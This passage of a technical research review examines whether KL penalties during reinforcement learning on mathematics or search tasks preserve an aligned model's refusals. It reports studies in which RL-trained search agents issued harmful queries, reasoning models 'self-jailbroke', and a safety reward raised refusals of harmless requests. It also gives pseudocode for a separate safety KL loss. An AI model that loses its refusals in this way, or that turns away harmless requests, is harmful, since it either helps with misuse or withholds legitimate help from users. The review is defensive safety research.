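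The audit also measured reverse KL on the test prompts, which a mathematics run's KL curve does not cover. On toxicity prompts with a neutral system message, DeepScaleR's reverse KL from the Qwen instruct model was 346 nats (units of KL computed with natural logarithms). The figure was 357 for the distilled model that DeepScaleR started from and 474 for s1.1-1.5B, an SFT model. DeepScaleR was slightly closer to the instruct model than the distilled model was on all six prompt sets for which the audit reports KL. Most of the distance therefore probably predates RL, and if the RL run used the distilled model as its reference policy, its measured KL would not include that distance.

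A large KL from the instruct model does not necessarily mean that a model refuses less. The KL for a whole response is the KL for the reasoning plus the average KL for the answer given that reasoning. A model that has learned to write a long chain of thought can therefore have a large KL from one that answers straight away, even if both end with the same refusal. KL also varies greatly with the prompts. DeepScaleR was about 8 nats from the instruct model on questions about recent events and 19 to 23 nats on moral questions. Kini and colleagues found that the models with the largest KL tended to have the worst results, but they describe this as a diagnostic, not as evidence of causation.

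### Search agents

The clearest evidence that RL can weaken an aligned model's behaviour comes from Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They used PPO or GRPO to train instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer ordinary trivia questions with a search engine. The reward depended mainly on the answer and its format. Every main run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

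The researchers then gave the models harmful instructions from four benchmarks. A judge model scored how firmly each model refused, how safe its answer was and how safe each of its search queries was, on a scale converted to 0–100. On plain requests, RL had not weakened refusals. The RL-trained Qwen model scored 92.5 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for its instruct version. For Llama, the scores were 97.1 and 96.2. The Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime, but the Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, despite its high refusal score.

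The results changed when something led the model to search before it could refuse. The RL models then tended to search for the harmful thing itself and follow up with similar searches. Their search safety was up to 68.6% lower than that of the instruct models for Qwen, and up to 69.6% lower for Llama. The search results also influenced what the models wrote next, and the RL models' refusal scores fell by up to 23.8%. The instruct models were not robust either. In a related experiment, apparently under similar conditions, their search safety started at only 36.1 for Qwen and 27.6 for Llama.

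Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the reward. A query that closely matches the question usually finds the answer, so RL strengthens the model's habit of searching for exactly what the user asked. On a plain request, the model refuses before it searches, so the habit does little harm. When the model searches first, there is no earlier refusal to limit the habit. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while search safety under these conditions fell. This fits the account in the previous section, in which rewarded updates on harmless prompts also change the answers to harmful ones.

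The researchers ran each setup with only one random seed, but the loss appeared in all four model sizes, with both algorithms and with both local and web search. GRPO caused a larger loss than PPO on average. They tested only search, so agents that run code or use other tools could behave differently.

One remedy does not need harmful prompts during RL. It first uses harmful requests to find a direction in the instruct model's activations that separates harmful search queries from harmless ones. Then, during training on ordinary questions, it reduces the reward whenever a search query's activations fall toward the harmful side of that direction. This restored search safety to the instruct model's level with little loss of accuracy. Adding 8,000 harmful examples to the training data did not improve on this result.

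The remedy runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, ten times the value in the main runs. In one control, the researchers replaced the harmful direction with a random one that no training query ever leaned towards, so the remedy's extra penalty was always zero. Search safety did not recover. If the control also used β = 0.01, a tenfold stronger KL penalty on ordinary questions was not enough to protect the model's behaviour on harmful ones.

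### Why the results differ

The starting model seems to explain most of the disagreement. The studies all discuss RL-trained models, but the RL did not begin from the same place:

| RL-trained model | RL started from | β | Result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter mathematics model (Cho and colleagues) | Aligned instruct model | 0.001 | Harmful answers rose from 9.8% to 13.8% |
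| Search agents (Yang and colleagues) | Aligned instruct models | 0.001 | Refusal scores held on plain requests and fell when a search came first |
| UniReason (Yong and Bach) | Pretrained model | 0 | Harmful answers in the 60–95% range |
| Nemotron (Yong and Bach) | Distilled reasoning model | Not listed | Harmful answers in the 60–95% range |
| DeepScaleR (Kini and colleagues) | Distilled reasoning model | Not listed | Not tested |

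Only the first two rows show what happens to an aligned model's refusals during RL. The very high rates of harmful answers all come from models that had already been through distillation or had never received chat alignment.

Measured rates of harmful answers also depend on the judge and the prompts. s1.1-32B gave harmful answers 44% of the time across the five prompt sets used by Cho and colleagues, but at least 60% of the time in Yong and Bach's study. Yong and Bach count any answer that scores above 1 out of 5 as harmful, and a score of 2 can mean general but vague guidance, whereas HarmBench's classifier is instructed to ignore vague answers. The lower threshold cannot fully explain the higher rate, because Yong and Bach's baseline models stayed below 5% under the same rule. In a sample of self-jailbreaking responses from s1.1-7B, about 90% scored 3, which means an accurate outline with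 some specific details.

The result can even reverse depending on which harmful requests are tested. After SFT, OpenThinker gave harmful answers to 33% of the Q-Harm questions, compared with 10% for its starting model. On the hate-speech instructions in I-CoNa, the rate fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that small differences in the first sentence of a distilled model's reasoning can fully determine whether it refuses. Cho and colleagues started every response with "Let's think step by step" and left out the usual chat formatting. An aligned model learned to refuse in its chat format, so leaving it out may have weakened refusals before any RL. This could partly explain why Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.8% of their prompts. In a separate test, the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter RLVR model changed when they removed the step-by-step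 sentence.

More reasoning can make the same weights less safe. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), a measure of alignment loss rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 reasoning tokens for Qwen3-8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-14B. The measure seems to involve altered inputs, so it should not be read as a refusal rate. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, likewise found that certain reasoning patterns can bring out misalignment, whether they are introduced during training or only at inference. Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model that answers directly therefore mixes the effect of changed weights with the effect of longer reasoning. Isolating the effect of training would require giving both models the same prompt and the same token budget for reasoning.

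The effect of training length is harder to judge. Cho and colleagues' aligned models barely improved at mathematics, so their results are weak evidence about a run that continues until the model is much better. In the search agents, alignment loss kept growing over 200 steps. Springer and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning also suggests that alignment loss can start slowly and then accelerate, so a short run would look safer than a long one with the same settings.

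The value of β cannot explain the differences between the two studies that started from aligned models. Cho and colleagues' largest run and Yang and colleagues' main runs both used β = 0.001, which by the calculation in the first section is a weak penalty even on the training prompts. Neither study repeated a run with β at zero and otherwise unchanged, so the refusals that remained might have survived without a KL penalty.

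## Does a KL penalty on domain prompts protect refusals indirectly?

The penalty may help somewhat, but the evidence is weak. A penalty on mathematics prompts does not guarantee anything about behavior on harmful prompts, but it could protect refusals indirectly if a model that changes less on mathematics also changes less everywhere else. Experiments on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, support part of this idea, because models that drift less on a new task usually forget less. But in the most direct comparison, removing the penalty made little difference in most runs, and none of these experiments reports refusals separately after domain RL.

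### Drift on the new task and forgetting elsewhere

The best case for indirect protection comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics questions, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying settings such as the learning rate. They tested every model on its new task and on six older benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the older benchmarks barely changed. SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost much more on those benchmarks.

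The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts. In the language models, a quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

The figure was 96% in a toy image task, where it was possible to run far more experiments and train each model to the end. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. It was then trained further on the digits alone and tested for how much it had forgotten about clothing. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. One SFT version used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, which forced the network to stop spreading its answers over several digits. Across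 about 500 trained models and checkpoints per method, the relationship between forgetting and KL followed the same curve for RL and SFT.

Other measures predicted forgetting less well. Reverse KL, which the usual penalty limits, predicted it almost as well as the best measure in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and measures of activation change had values of about 0.5.

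This correlation could come from some other difference between RL and SFT, so Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the KL deliberately. For each digit image, they calculated an "oracle distribution", the always-correct distribution over labels closest to the starting model, and used labels drawn from it for SFT. If KL determines forgetting, SFT on these labels should forget the least, and it did forget less than RL. In another test, SFT on an RL-trained network's answers matched that network on both tasks. At least in this toy task, forgetting seems to depend on the model's final distribution rather than the algorithm used to train it.

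### Why RL drifts less even without a penalty

They attribute this to RL training a model on its own answers. Among distributions that are always correct, the filtered model from the first section, which keeps only the correct answers, has the smallest reverse KL from the original model. When the reward is 1 or 0, each policy gradient step moves the model towards the filtered version of its current policy. The researchers prove that repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy nearest the original model, under assumptions about the set of available policies that neural networks do not generally meet. SFT on text from another source does not tend to stay close to the original model in this way, because the text may be very different from anything the model would write.

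An experiment on the chemistry task supports this. Models trained on their own answers, using either GRPO or a simpler form of RL that keeps only the correct answers, drifted less and forgot less than models trained with ordinary SFT or with SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers that other models wrote. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

Under this explanation, the penalty has little effect. The RL runs on language models all used β = 0 and still stayed close to the starting model. One version of the toy task used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. At the usual values of β, the best policy under a penalty is also close to the filtered model, so in theory training with or without the penalty produces nearly the same policy. A penalty might still matter in a long or unstable run that departs from the theory.

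The six older benchmarks also don't test refusals. TruthfulQA is probably the closest to a safety test, but it measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Refusals could be more fragile than general knowledge, since a small change in how a response begins can decide whether the model refuses.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage older abilities. One clue from their toy task is that training steps that changed the digit answers more, as measured by KL, also tended to point more in the direction that worsens the clothing answers.

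### Training with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty itself and included safety among the abilities a model might forget. They trained four instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three target tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target number. GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05. SFT used correct answers from a larger Llama model as training data.

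After each run, they tested the model on the other two target tasks, the MATH benchmark and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Their measure of forgetting is the average fall in accuracy over these five, in percentage points. For the larger models, the results were:

| Model | Trained on | Average fall after SFT | Average fall after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 27.8 | 3.4 |
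| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative number means that the model improved on average. GRPO usually learned the target task at least as well as SFT, although SFT gained more on IFEval.

These averages are encouraging about safety, but they cannot rule out larger falls on the two safety datasets. Chen and colleagues publish no separate scores for those datasets, even in their appendix. The average would fall by only 0.2 points if both safety scores fell by 5 points and the other three rose by 3. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell by 3.4 points after IFEval training, which would mean a fall of 8.5 points on each safety dataset if the whole loss were split equally between them. Nothing suggests that the losses were concentrated in this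 way.

To test whether the penalty explained the low forgetting, Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs with β = 0. The balance between learning the target task and forgetting the others stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, where the penalty apparently helped. Among the GRPO runs with a penalty, the Llama runs on IFEval also had the most forgetting. The penalty may therefore make little difference when RL causes almost no forgetting anyway, and help when RL would cause more, but one target task in one model family is weak evidence for this.

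Their other comparisons also suggest that RL forgets less because it trains on answers the model writes during training. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, led to less learning than GRPO but similarly little forgetting in most cases. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused heavy forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

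They illustrate the idea with a one-dimensional simulation. One hump of a distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the model has only one hump, minimising reverse KL to the target, as RL does, loses more of the old hump than minimising forward KL, as SFT does. When the model starts with two humps, minimising reverse KL moves the second towards the target and leaves the first mostly unchanged, although the model still forgets if the target is far away. But the two humps have separate positions and widths, and share only the parameter that divides probability between them. In this respect, the simulation is more like the lookup table from the second section than a network that uses the same weights for both mathematics answers and refusals.

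### How well KL predicts forgetting across tasks

Chen and colleagues also checked the proposed link between KL and forgetting in their two smallest models. Across all target tasks and training methods, forward KL on the target task had a correlation of 0.52 with the average performance drop on other tasks. A linear fit would therefore have an R² of about 0.27, well below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*.

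Much of the gap probably comes from mixing tasks. KL reached about 800 to 1,250 in the SFT runs on Countdown, but no run exceeded 50 on MMLU. If the correlation is computed separately for each target task from the same figures, it is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for the other two. But each of these correlations uses only six runs and mostly reflects the difference between GRPO and SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, a larger KL often came with less forgetting.

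A higher KL did not always come with a larger loss on other tasks. After SFT on its own earlier answers to MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on the other tasks. After GRPO on the same task, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points. A team could not use these results to set a safe KL level for a different model.

### Why a good predictor need not be a good constraint

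The studies compare KL and forgetting among models that ordinary training produced. Preventing forgetting is harder than predicting it, because a constraint has to rule out the models that forget. In the two-weight example from the second section, the model lost most of its refusals while KL on the mathematics problem barely rose. Such models might be rare in practice, and KL on mathematics would then still predict forgetting well across most runs. But a KL penalty on mathematics would not prevent training from producing such a model.

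The correlation also does not show what happens when a team adds a penalty. A high learning rate can both raise KL on the new task and disturb older abilities, so KL and forgetting will rise together across runs. A penalty lowers KL differently, and it might mostly correct the wording of mathematics answers while leaving the changes that affect refusals in place. The oracle test is some evidence against this worry, since it lowered KL deliberately and forgetting fell too. But it used a small image network and lowered KL by choosing better labels, not by adding a penalty. The comparison of β = 0.05 with β = 0 is more relevant, and the penalty usually made no clear difference there. A later section covers the results of using KL on the training data against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow flawed data leads to broad harmful behaviour.

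Shenfeld and colleagues say it is practical to measure KL on the new task because a language model has too many earlier abilities for anyone to test them all. This argument is good for general knowledge but weaker for refusals, because a team can write down a few hundred harmful requests and measure KL on them directly.

### Preparing refusals for later training

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, approach the problem from the other end. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes the safety training that comes before domain training. It looks for a model whose safety would survive any later change within a KL budget:

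maximise over π the minimum over Q of E over x from p [ E over y from Q of r(x, y) ], where E over x from p [ KL(Q(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ] ≤ ρ

Here π is the model in safety training, Q is any later version of it, r is the reward, and ρ is the budget. The full objective also includes the usual penalty on distance from the model before safety training.

The guarantee depends on p, the distribution of prompts over which both averages are taken. In the safety experiments, p consists of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from the safety stage. A later mathematics run therefore stays within the budget only if the model's answers to those prompts change little. A KL penalty on mathematics problems does not ensure this, for the same reason that it does not protect refusals directly. FRPO can make refusals more robust, but a penalty on mathematics problems still does not limit how much the refusals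 change.

The minimum over all later models sounds impossible to compute, but it reduces to a simple formula. Instead of the average reward for each prompt, FRPO maximises

−λ · log E over y from π of exp(−r(x, y)/λ)

where a smaller λ gives more weight to bad responses. Suppose a model earns 1 when it refuses a harmful request and 0 when it complies, and it refuses 90% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 the formula gives only about 0.45. A model that earned 0.9 on every response would keep its 0.9. FRPO thus favours models that respond safely every time over those that are safe on average. As λ grows, the method turns into GRPO.

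Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety with GRPO or FRPO and then fine-tuned them on other data. After SFT on GSM8K or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, so the difference in refusals was not simply due to the FRPO models learning less from the new data. Early in the Alpaca runs, when fine-tuning had barely changed the model, the GRPO version had the higher safety reward, but this advantage disappeared as KL grew.

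Most of this evidence comes from SFT. One experiment used RL for the later stage, on UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset. Smaller values of λ again preserved safety better, but helpfulness improved slightly less. The paper's other experiment tested how well math ability, rather than refusals, survived later SFT on code. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from about 73% to 42.3% for the GRPO model and to 64.5% for the best FRPO model.

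The KL budget is also looser than it may appear. The derivation measures KL over whole responses, but the researchers choose λ using KL per token, with values from 0.02 to 0.3. At 0.3 nats per token, the KL for a 100-token response would be 30 nats, while going from 99% refusals to 1% takes only about 4.5 nats. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a model within that range will still refuse, so the case for FRPO depends on the experiments. FRPO is also of little use to a team that starts from someone else's aligned model, unless the team repeats the safety training.

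### Moving the penalty to the earlier task's prompts

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that compute the KL penalty on prompts for the ability to be preserved. Three Qwen3 models were trained with RL for 200 steps on mathematics, then for 600 or 800 steps on general chat, where a reward model scored the answers. During the chat stage, the KL penalty was computed only on prompts from the earlier mathematics training, using up to 512 of them. Mathematics is the ability to be preserved in these experiments, as refusals are in domain RL.

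The average score on three mathematics tests shows how much each version kept:

| Model | Before chat RL | No KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

In the column without KL, the models forgot a great deal, especially the smallest one, even though they trained on their own answers. RL's natural tendency to stay close to the starting model therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting. The long second stage and the learned reward may have contributed to the forgetting.

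Forward KL on the mathematics prompts, with a coefficient of 1, prevented much of the loss at all three model sizes. Reverse KL helped the two smaller models but failed badly at 4 billion parameters, where the chat score also fell well below that of the run without KL. The researchers had chosen the reverse KL coefficient, 0.001, on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it may have been a poor setting for the larger one. They did not try a penalty on the chat prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have protected mathematics too.

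The last column is the paper's method, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL). Forward KL splits into three parts, which measure changes in how often the model is right, in its mix of right answers, and in its mix of wrong ones. CoKL keeps only the second. If the reference policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise, a model that solves it by each method half the time has a CoKL penalty of zero. The model can stop making mistakes without a penalty as long as it uses the two methods in the same proportion as the reference policy.

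That freedom helps with mathematics but could be dangerous for refusals. The experiments did not test refusals, but a team could apply CoKL to them by counting a refusal as the right answer to a harmful request. A model that went from refusing 99% of the time to 10%, with the same mix of wordings when it did refuse, would then have a CoKL penalty of zero. As a partial safeguard, when none of the eight rollouts for a prompt is right, CoKL's loss makes the reference policy's right answers more likely. This would do little until most refusals had gone, because a model that still refuses half the time would produce eight rollouts without a refusal only about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 43% for a model that refuses 10% of the time.

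The researchers also tried adding a term that applies when the share of right answers in a batch falls below the reference policy's. On mathematics, it did not help consistently and lowered the chat scores. It might matter more for refusals, where the main goal is to preserve that share. Full forward KL already penalises a change in the share, so it seems the better starting point for harmful prompts.

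## How are safety prompts added to the KL batch?

For the KL penalty to cover refusals, a team has to compute it on harmful prompts. There are three main ways to do this:

- The team can mix harmful prompts into the RL batch and give every response to them the same reward, so that only the KL term acts on them.
- It can mix them in and also reward safe responses.
- It can leave the RL batch alone and add a separate KL loss, with its own coefficient, on a fixed set of safety prompts called an anchor set.

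### Constant reward

If the team adds requests for help with weapons to a mathematics batch and gives every answer to them a reward of zero, every advantage for those requests is also zero, as it is for a mathematics problem that every rollout solves. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such requests can then change the weights only through a separate KL term in the loss.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the reward signal vanished and the KL term dominated the update on 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The same algebra applies to a harmful request when every response receives the same reward.

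The KL term has no effect at the start of the run. For each token, the gradient of GRPO's KL formula is (1 − q) times the gradient of the token's log-probability, where q is again the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the trained model's. The two models are identical at first, so q is 1 and the gradient is zero. The term begins to pull the model back toward the reference policy only after updates on mathematics have changed its answers to harmful prompts.

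The penalty also grows slowly at first. Take a harmful prompt that the reference policy refuses 99% of the time:

| Refusal rate after training | Lowest possible reverse KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.15 |

These figures are minimums because the calculation counts all refusals as one outcome and all other answers as another. Changes in wording can only increase them. A model can therefore go from refusing 99% of the time to 90% with almost no KL penalty, and the refusal rate settles where the effect of the penalty balances that of the mathematics updates.

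Some training recipes would discard safety prompts. *DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which drops any prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. A filter that checks for identical rewards would drop every safety prompt with a constant reward, along with its KL term. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts the success rate before generating any rollouts and keeps prompts of intermediate difficulty, so it would probably drop the safety prompts too. A team using either method has to exempt the safety prompts from filtering.

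### When β cancels

The placement of the KL penalty matters a great deal once the batch contains safety prompts with a constant reward. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, β cancels out for those prompts. Without safety prompts, the placement matters little for refusals, because both placements use the same prompts (see the first section).

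Let K_i be the summed log-ratio of rollout i, and c the constant reward. The adjusted reward is c − β·K_i. Subtracting the group's average removes c, and the standard deviation of what remains is β times the standard deviation of K. The advantage is therefore

A_i = −(K_i − mean(K)) / std(K)

Suppose four rollouts have log-ratios of 0.02, 0, −0.01 and 0.03. Their advantages are −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 and −1.26, whether β is 0.001 or 0.1. They would also be the same if all four log-ratios were a hundred times larger. The update still tends to move the model towards the reference policy, but a trivial drift produces as strong a push as a serious one, and lowering β does not weaken it. (Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which gives β some effect again when the differences are tiny.)

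Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that putting the KL penalty in the reward also distorts training on ordinary prompts, because the penalty changes the average and standard deviation that GRPO uses to compare right and wrong answers. They recommend computing advantages from the reward alone and adding the KL term afterwards. Keeping KL in the loss, as the original GRPO does, also avoids the cancellation.

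Even then, β is weaker relative to the mathematics updates than its value suggests. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on path planning for self-driving cars, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation therefore at least doubles its weight relative to β. If only one rollout in 64 is correct, the weight increases about eightfold. For harmful prompts with a constant reward, the KL term in the loss is not scaled up in this way, because it is never divided by the standard deviation.

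### Adding a safety reward

A team can also have a judge model score the answers to harmful prompts, for example with 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The KL term stays in the loss, so both it and the GRPO reward now encourage the model to keep refusing.

At first this reward has almost as little effect as a constant one. If a model refuses 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain only refusals and so provide no reward signal. When the refusal rate has fallen to 90%, 57% of groups contain at least one unsafe answer. If exactly one of the eight answers is unsafe, its advantage is −2.65, and each refusal gets +0.38. The KL term's coefficient on a token that training has made more likely cannot exceed β, which is 0.04 or less in many recipes. Once the model starts giving unsafe answers, the safety reward therefore corrects it much more strongly than the KL term does.

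The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, fits an equation for how fast RL changes a behaviour. In the equation, the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to its reward advantage and to π(1 − π), where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour. For the same reward advantage, a safety reward therefore changes the log-odds of refusal about 25 times more slowly when the model refuses in 99% of rollouts than when it refuses in 50%. The equation also implies that a behaviour with no reward advantage stays at its starting rate, but it leaves out interference from other prompts, which is the problem in domain RL.

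The drawback of a safety reward is that it can change how often the model refuses. Suppose the reference policy refuses a borderline request 30% of the time and the judge counts only refusals as safe. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy refuses the request almost every time, whereas a constant reward would keep the rate at 30%. One of Beam's teacher models went through an RL stage in which safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the training mixture. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% from before RL, and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later distillation stage partly reversed both changes. Safety was only one of many objectives in the RL stage, so the safety tasks may not account for all of the change.

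A common safeguard is to reward helpfulness on harmless prompts in the same run. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained on a mix of about 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, rewarding safety on the harmful ones and helpfulness on the rest. This gave a better balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals than training on harmful prompts alone.

With a safety reward, β also limits how far safety can improve. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which rewarded a model for confident answers as a proxy for safe ones, tried several values. With β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding benchmark. With β = 0.005, it resisted 98.3% and had the best general scores. With β = 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. Staying near the reference policy is less of a drawback for a team that only wants to keep existing refusals.

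### Dilution by prompt share and by length

When safety prompts share a batch and a coefficient with mathematics problems, their KL is averaged with that of the problems. Suppose harmful prompts make up 1% of the batch and the model's refusal rate on them falls from 99% to 10%. Each harmful prompt then has a KL of at least 3.8 nats, but this adds only 0.038 nats to the batch average. With β = 0.04, the objective falls by about 0.0015, which one extra correct answer in every 650 rollouts would offset.

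Response length can dilute the signal further, depending on how the trainer averages the loss. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then gives every response equal weight. *DAPO* averages over all tokens in the batch instead, because equal weights per response let long, repetitive answers escape with too little penalty. Suppose a recipe adopts this averaging but keeps a KL term. If 5% of the prompts get 50-token refusals and the rest get 3,000-token solutions, the safety prompts' share of the loss is

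(0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 3,000) ≈ 0.09%

GRPO's original averaging keeps the share at 5%, but it divides each response's KL by the response's length. Whether the model refuses or complies often depends on the first few words, so most of the KL may come from a few tokens. If the model complies in 500 tokens and the whole 3.8-nat difference arises at the first one, the average is only 0.0076 nats per token.

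A team could raise β to compensate, but this would also strengthen the penalty on mathematics and could slow learning there. Adding more safety prompts reduces the dilution, but they replace mathematics problems in the batch.

### A separate KL loss

A separate loss avoids both kinds of dilution. The trainer computes KL on the anchor set by itself, adds up the tokens of each response, averages over the safety prompts and multiplies the result by a coefficient λ. In pseudocode:

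```
reference = frozen copy of the aligned model
policy    = trainable copy of the aligned model

repeat for each training step:

    # Mathematics: ordinary GRPO
    for each x in a batch of mathematics problems:
        Y = G rollouts from policy for x
        R = checker's rewards for Y
        A = (R - mean(R)) / std(R)      # all zero if rewards are equal
    L_math = clipped GRPO loss from Y and A
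             + beta * KL on these rollouts     # beta may be zero

    # Safety: KL only, with no reward
    for each h in a sample of the anchor set:
        z = one response from policy for h
        K[h] = sum over positions t in z of
               KL( policy(next token | h, z before t)
                   || reference(next token | h, z before t) )
    L_anchor = mean of K[h] over the sampled prompts

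    update policy to reduce L_math + lambda * L_anchor
```

The number of mathematics problems and the length of their solutions no longer affect the weight of the safety prompts. With λ = 1, the penalty is at least 0.14 if the refusal rate on every anchor prompt falls from 99% to 90%, and at least 3.8 if it falls to 10%. In a shared batch with β = 0.04 and a 1% share for the safety prompts, their effective weight would be 0.0004. The team can also set β to zero for mathematics, as many recipes do, and still penalise drift on harmful prompts.

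K[h] compares the two models' full probability distributions at each position, not only the probabilities of the sampled token, which makes a small drift easier to detect. If the chance of opening with a refusal falls from 99% to 98%, most sampled responses are still refusals and show little difference, but the full distribution at the first token always shows the change.

The CoKL experiments in the previous section used this design in RL to preserve mathematical ability. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use it in SFT. Their loss is the new task's loss plus λ times a forward KL on a separate batch of replay data, which is text that represents what the model already knows. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The KL term almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.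 It worked equally well with text the model had generated itself and with another model's pretraining data. Training the model to reproduce that pretraining data, without the KL term, caused more forgetting than using no replay data.

The experiments did not test refusals. At every λ tried, tiny models trained almost to capacity could not learn a new language without losing some of the old one. The speed tests mixed new and replay text in one batch with a single loss. This is simpler, but the weight of the replay data again depends on its share of the batch.

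A team could also adjust λ during the run, but a rule designed for other objectives may adjust it the wrong way. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) mix general data into RLVR to reduce forgetting. Their method raises the weight of objectives that are still improving or fluctuating and lowers the weight of those that have levelled off. In experiments with models that handle images and text, it preserved general abilities better than training on reasoning alone. But if the formula were applied to an anchor loss, and KL doubled from one measuring window to the next while staying steady within each, KL would get about 5% less weight than an objective that had not changed. A rule for protecting refusals should give it more weight in that case.

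The pseudocode also has a gap that Yao and colleagues identify in GRPO's own penalty. An early token affects which later tokens the model writes, and so how much KL they add, but the gradient of a KL loss computed on sampled text omits this effect. Their correction makes each token's update depend on the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. The gap probably matters little when a model refuses in its first few words, but it could matter more for a reasoning model that refuses or complies after a long chain of thought.

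Generating a new z at every step keeps the estimate up to date with the model, but a team can also use stored responses, as the next section explains.

### A separate limit for each prompt

Even with a separate coefficient, averaging over the anchor set can hide a large change on one prompt. If the set has 100 prompts and the refusal rate falls from 99% to 10% on one of them, the average KL over the set again rises by only 0.038 nats. The model could therefore stop refusing on one rare subject with little change in the average.

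A constraint on each prompt addresses this. Instead of penalising the average, the team requires KL on every anchor prompt to stay below a limit ε. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, develop a method for such constraints, which they call pointwise. Each training example has its own multiplier, a number that rises while the example violates its limit and falls once it no longer does. Applied to anchor prompts, the method would give prompt h the weight

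w_h = max(0, λ_h + 2α(K_h − ε))

where λ_h is the prompt's multiplier, K_h is its KL, and α is a fixed constant. With ε = 0.05, α = 1 and multipliers that start at zero, a prompt with a KL of 0.02 has no weight at all. A prompt at 0.14 has a weight of about 0.2, and one at 3.8 has a weight of 7.5, which keeps growing while the violation lasts. The trainer therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model has drifted most.

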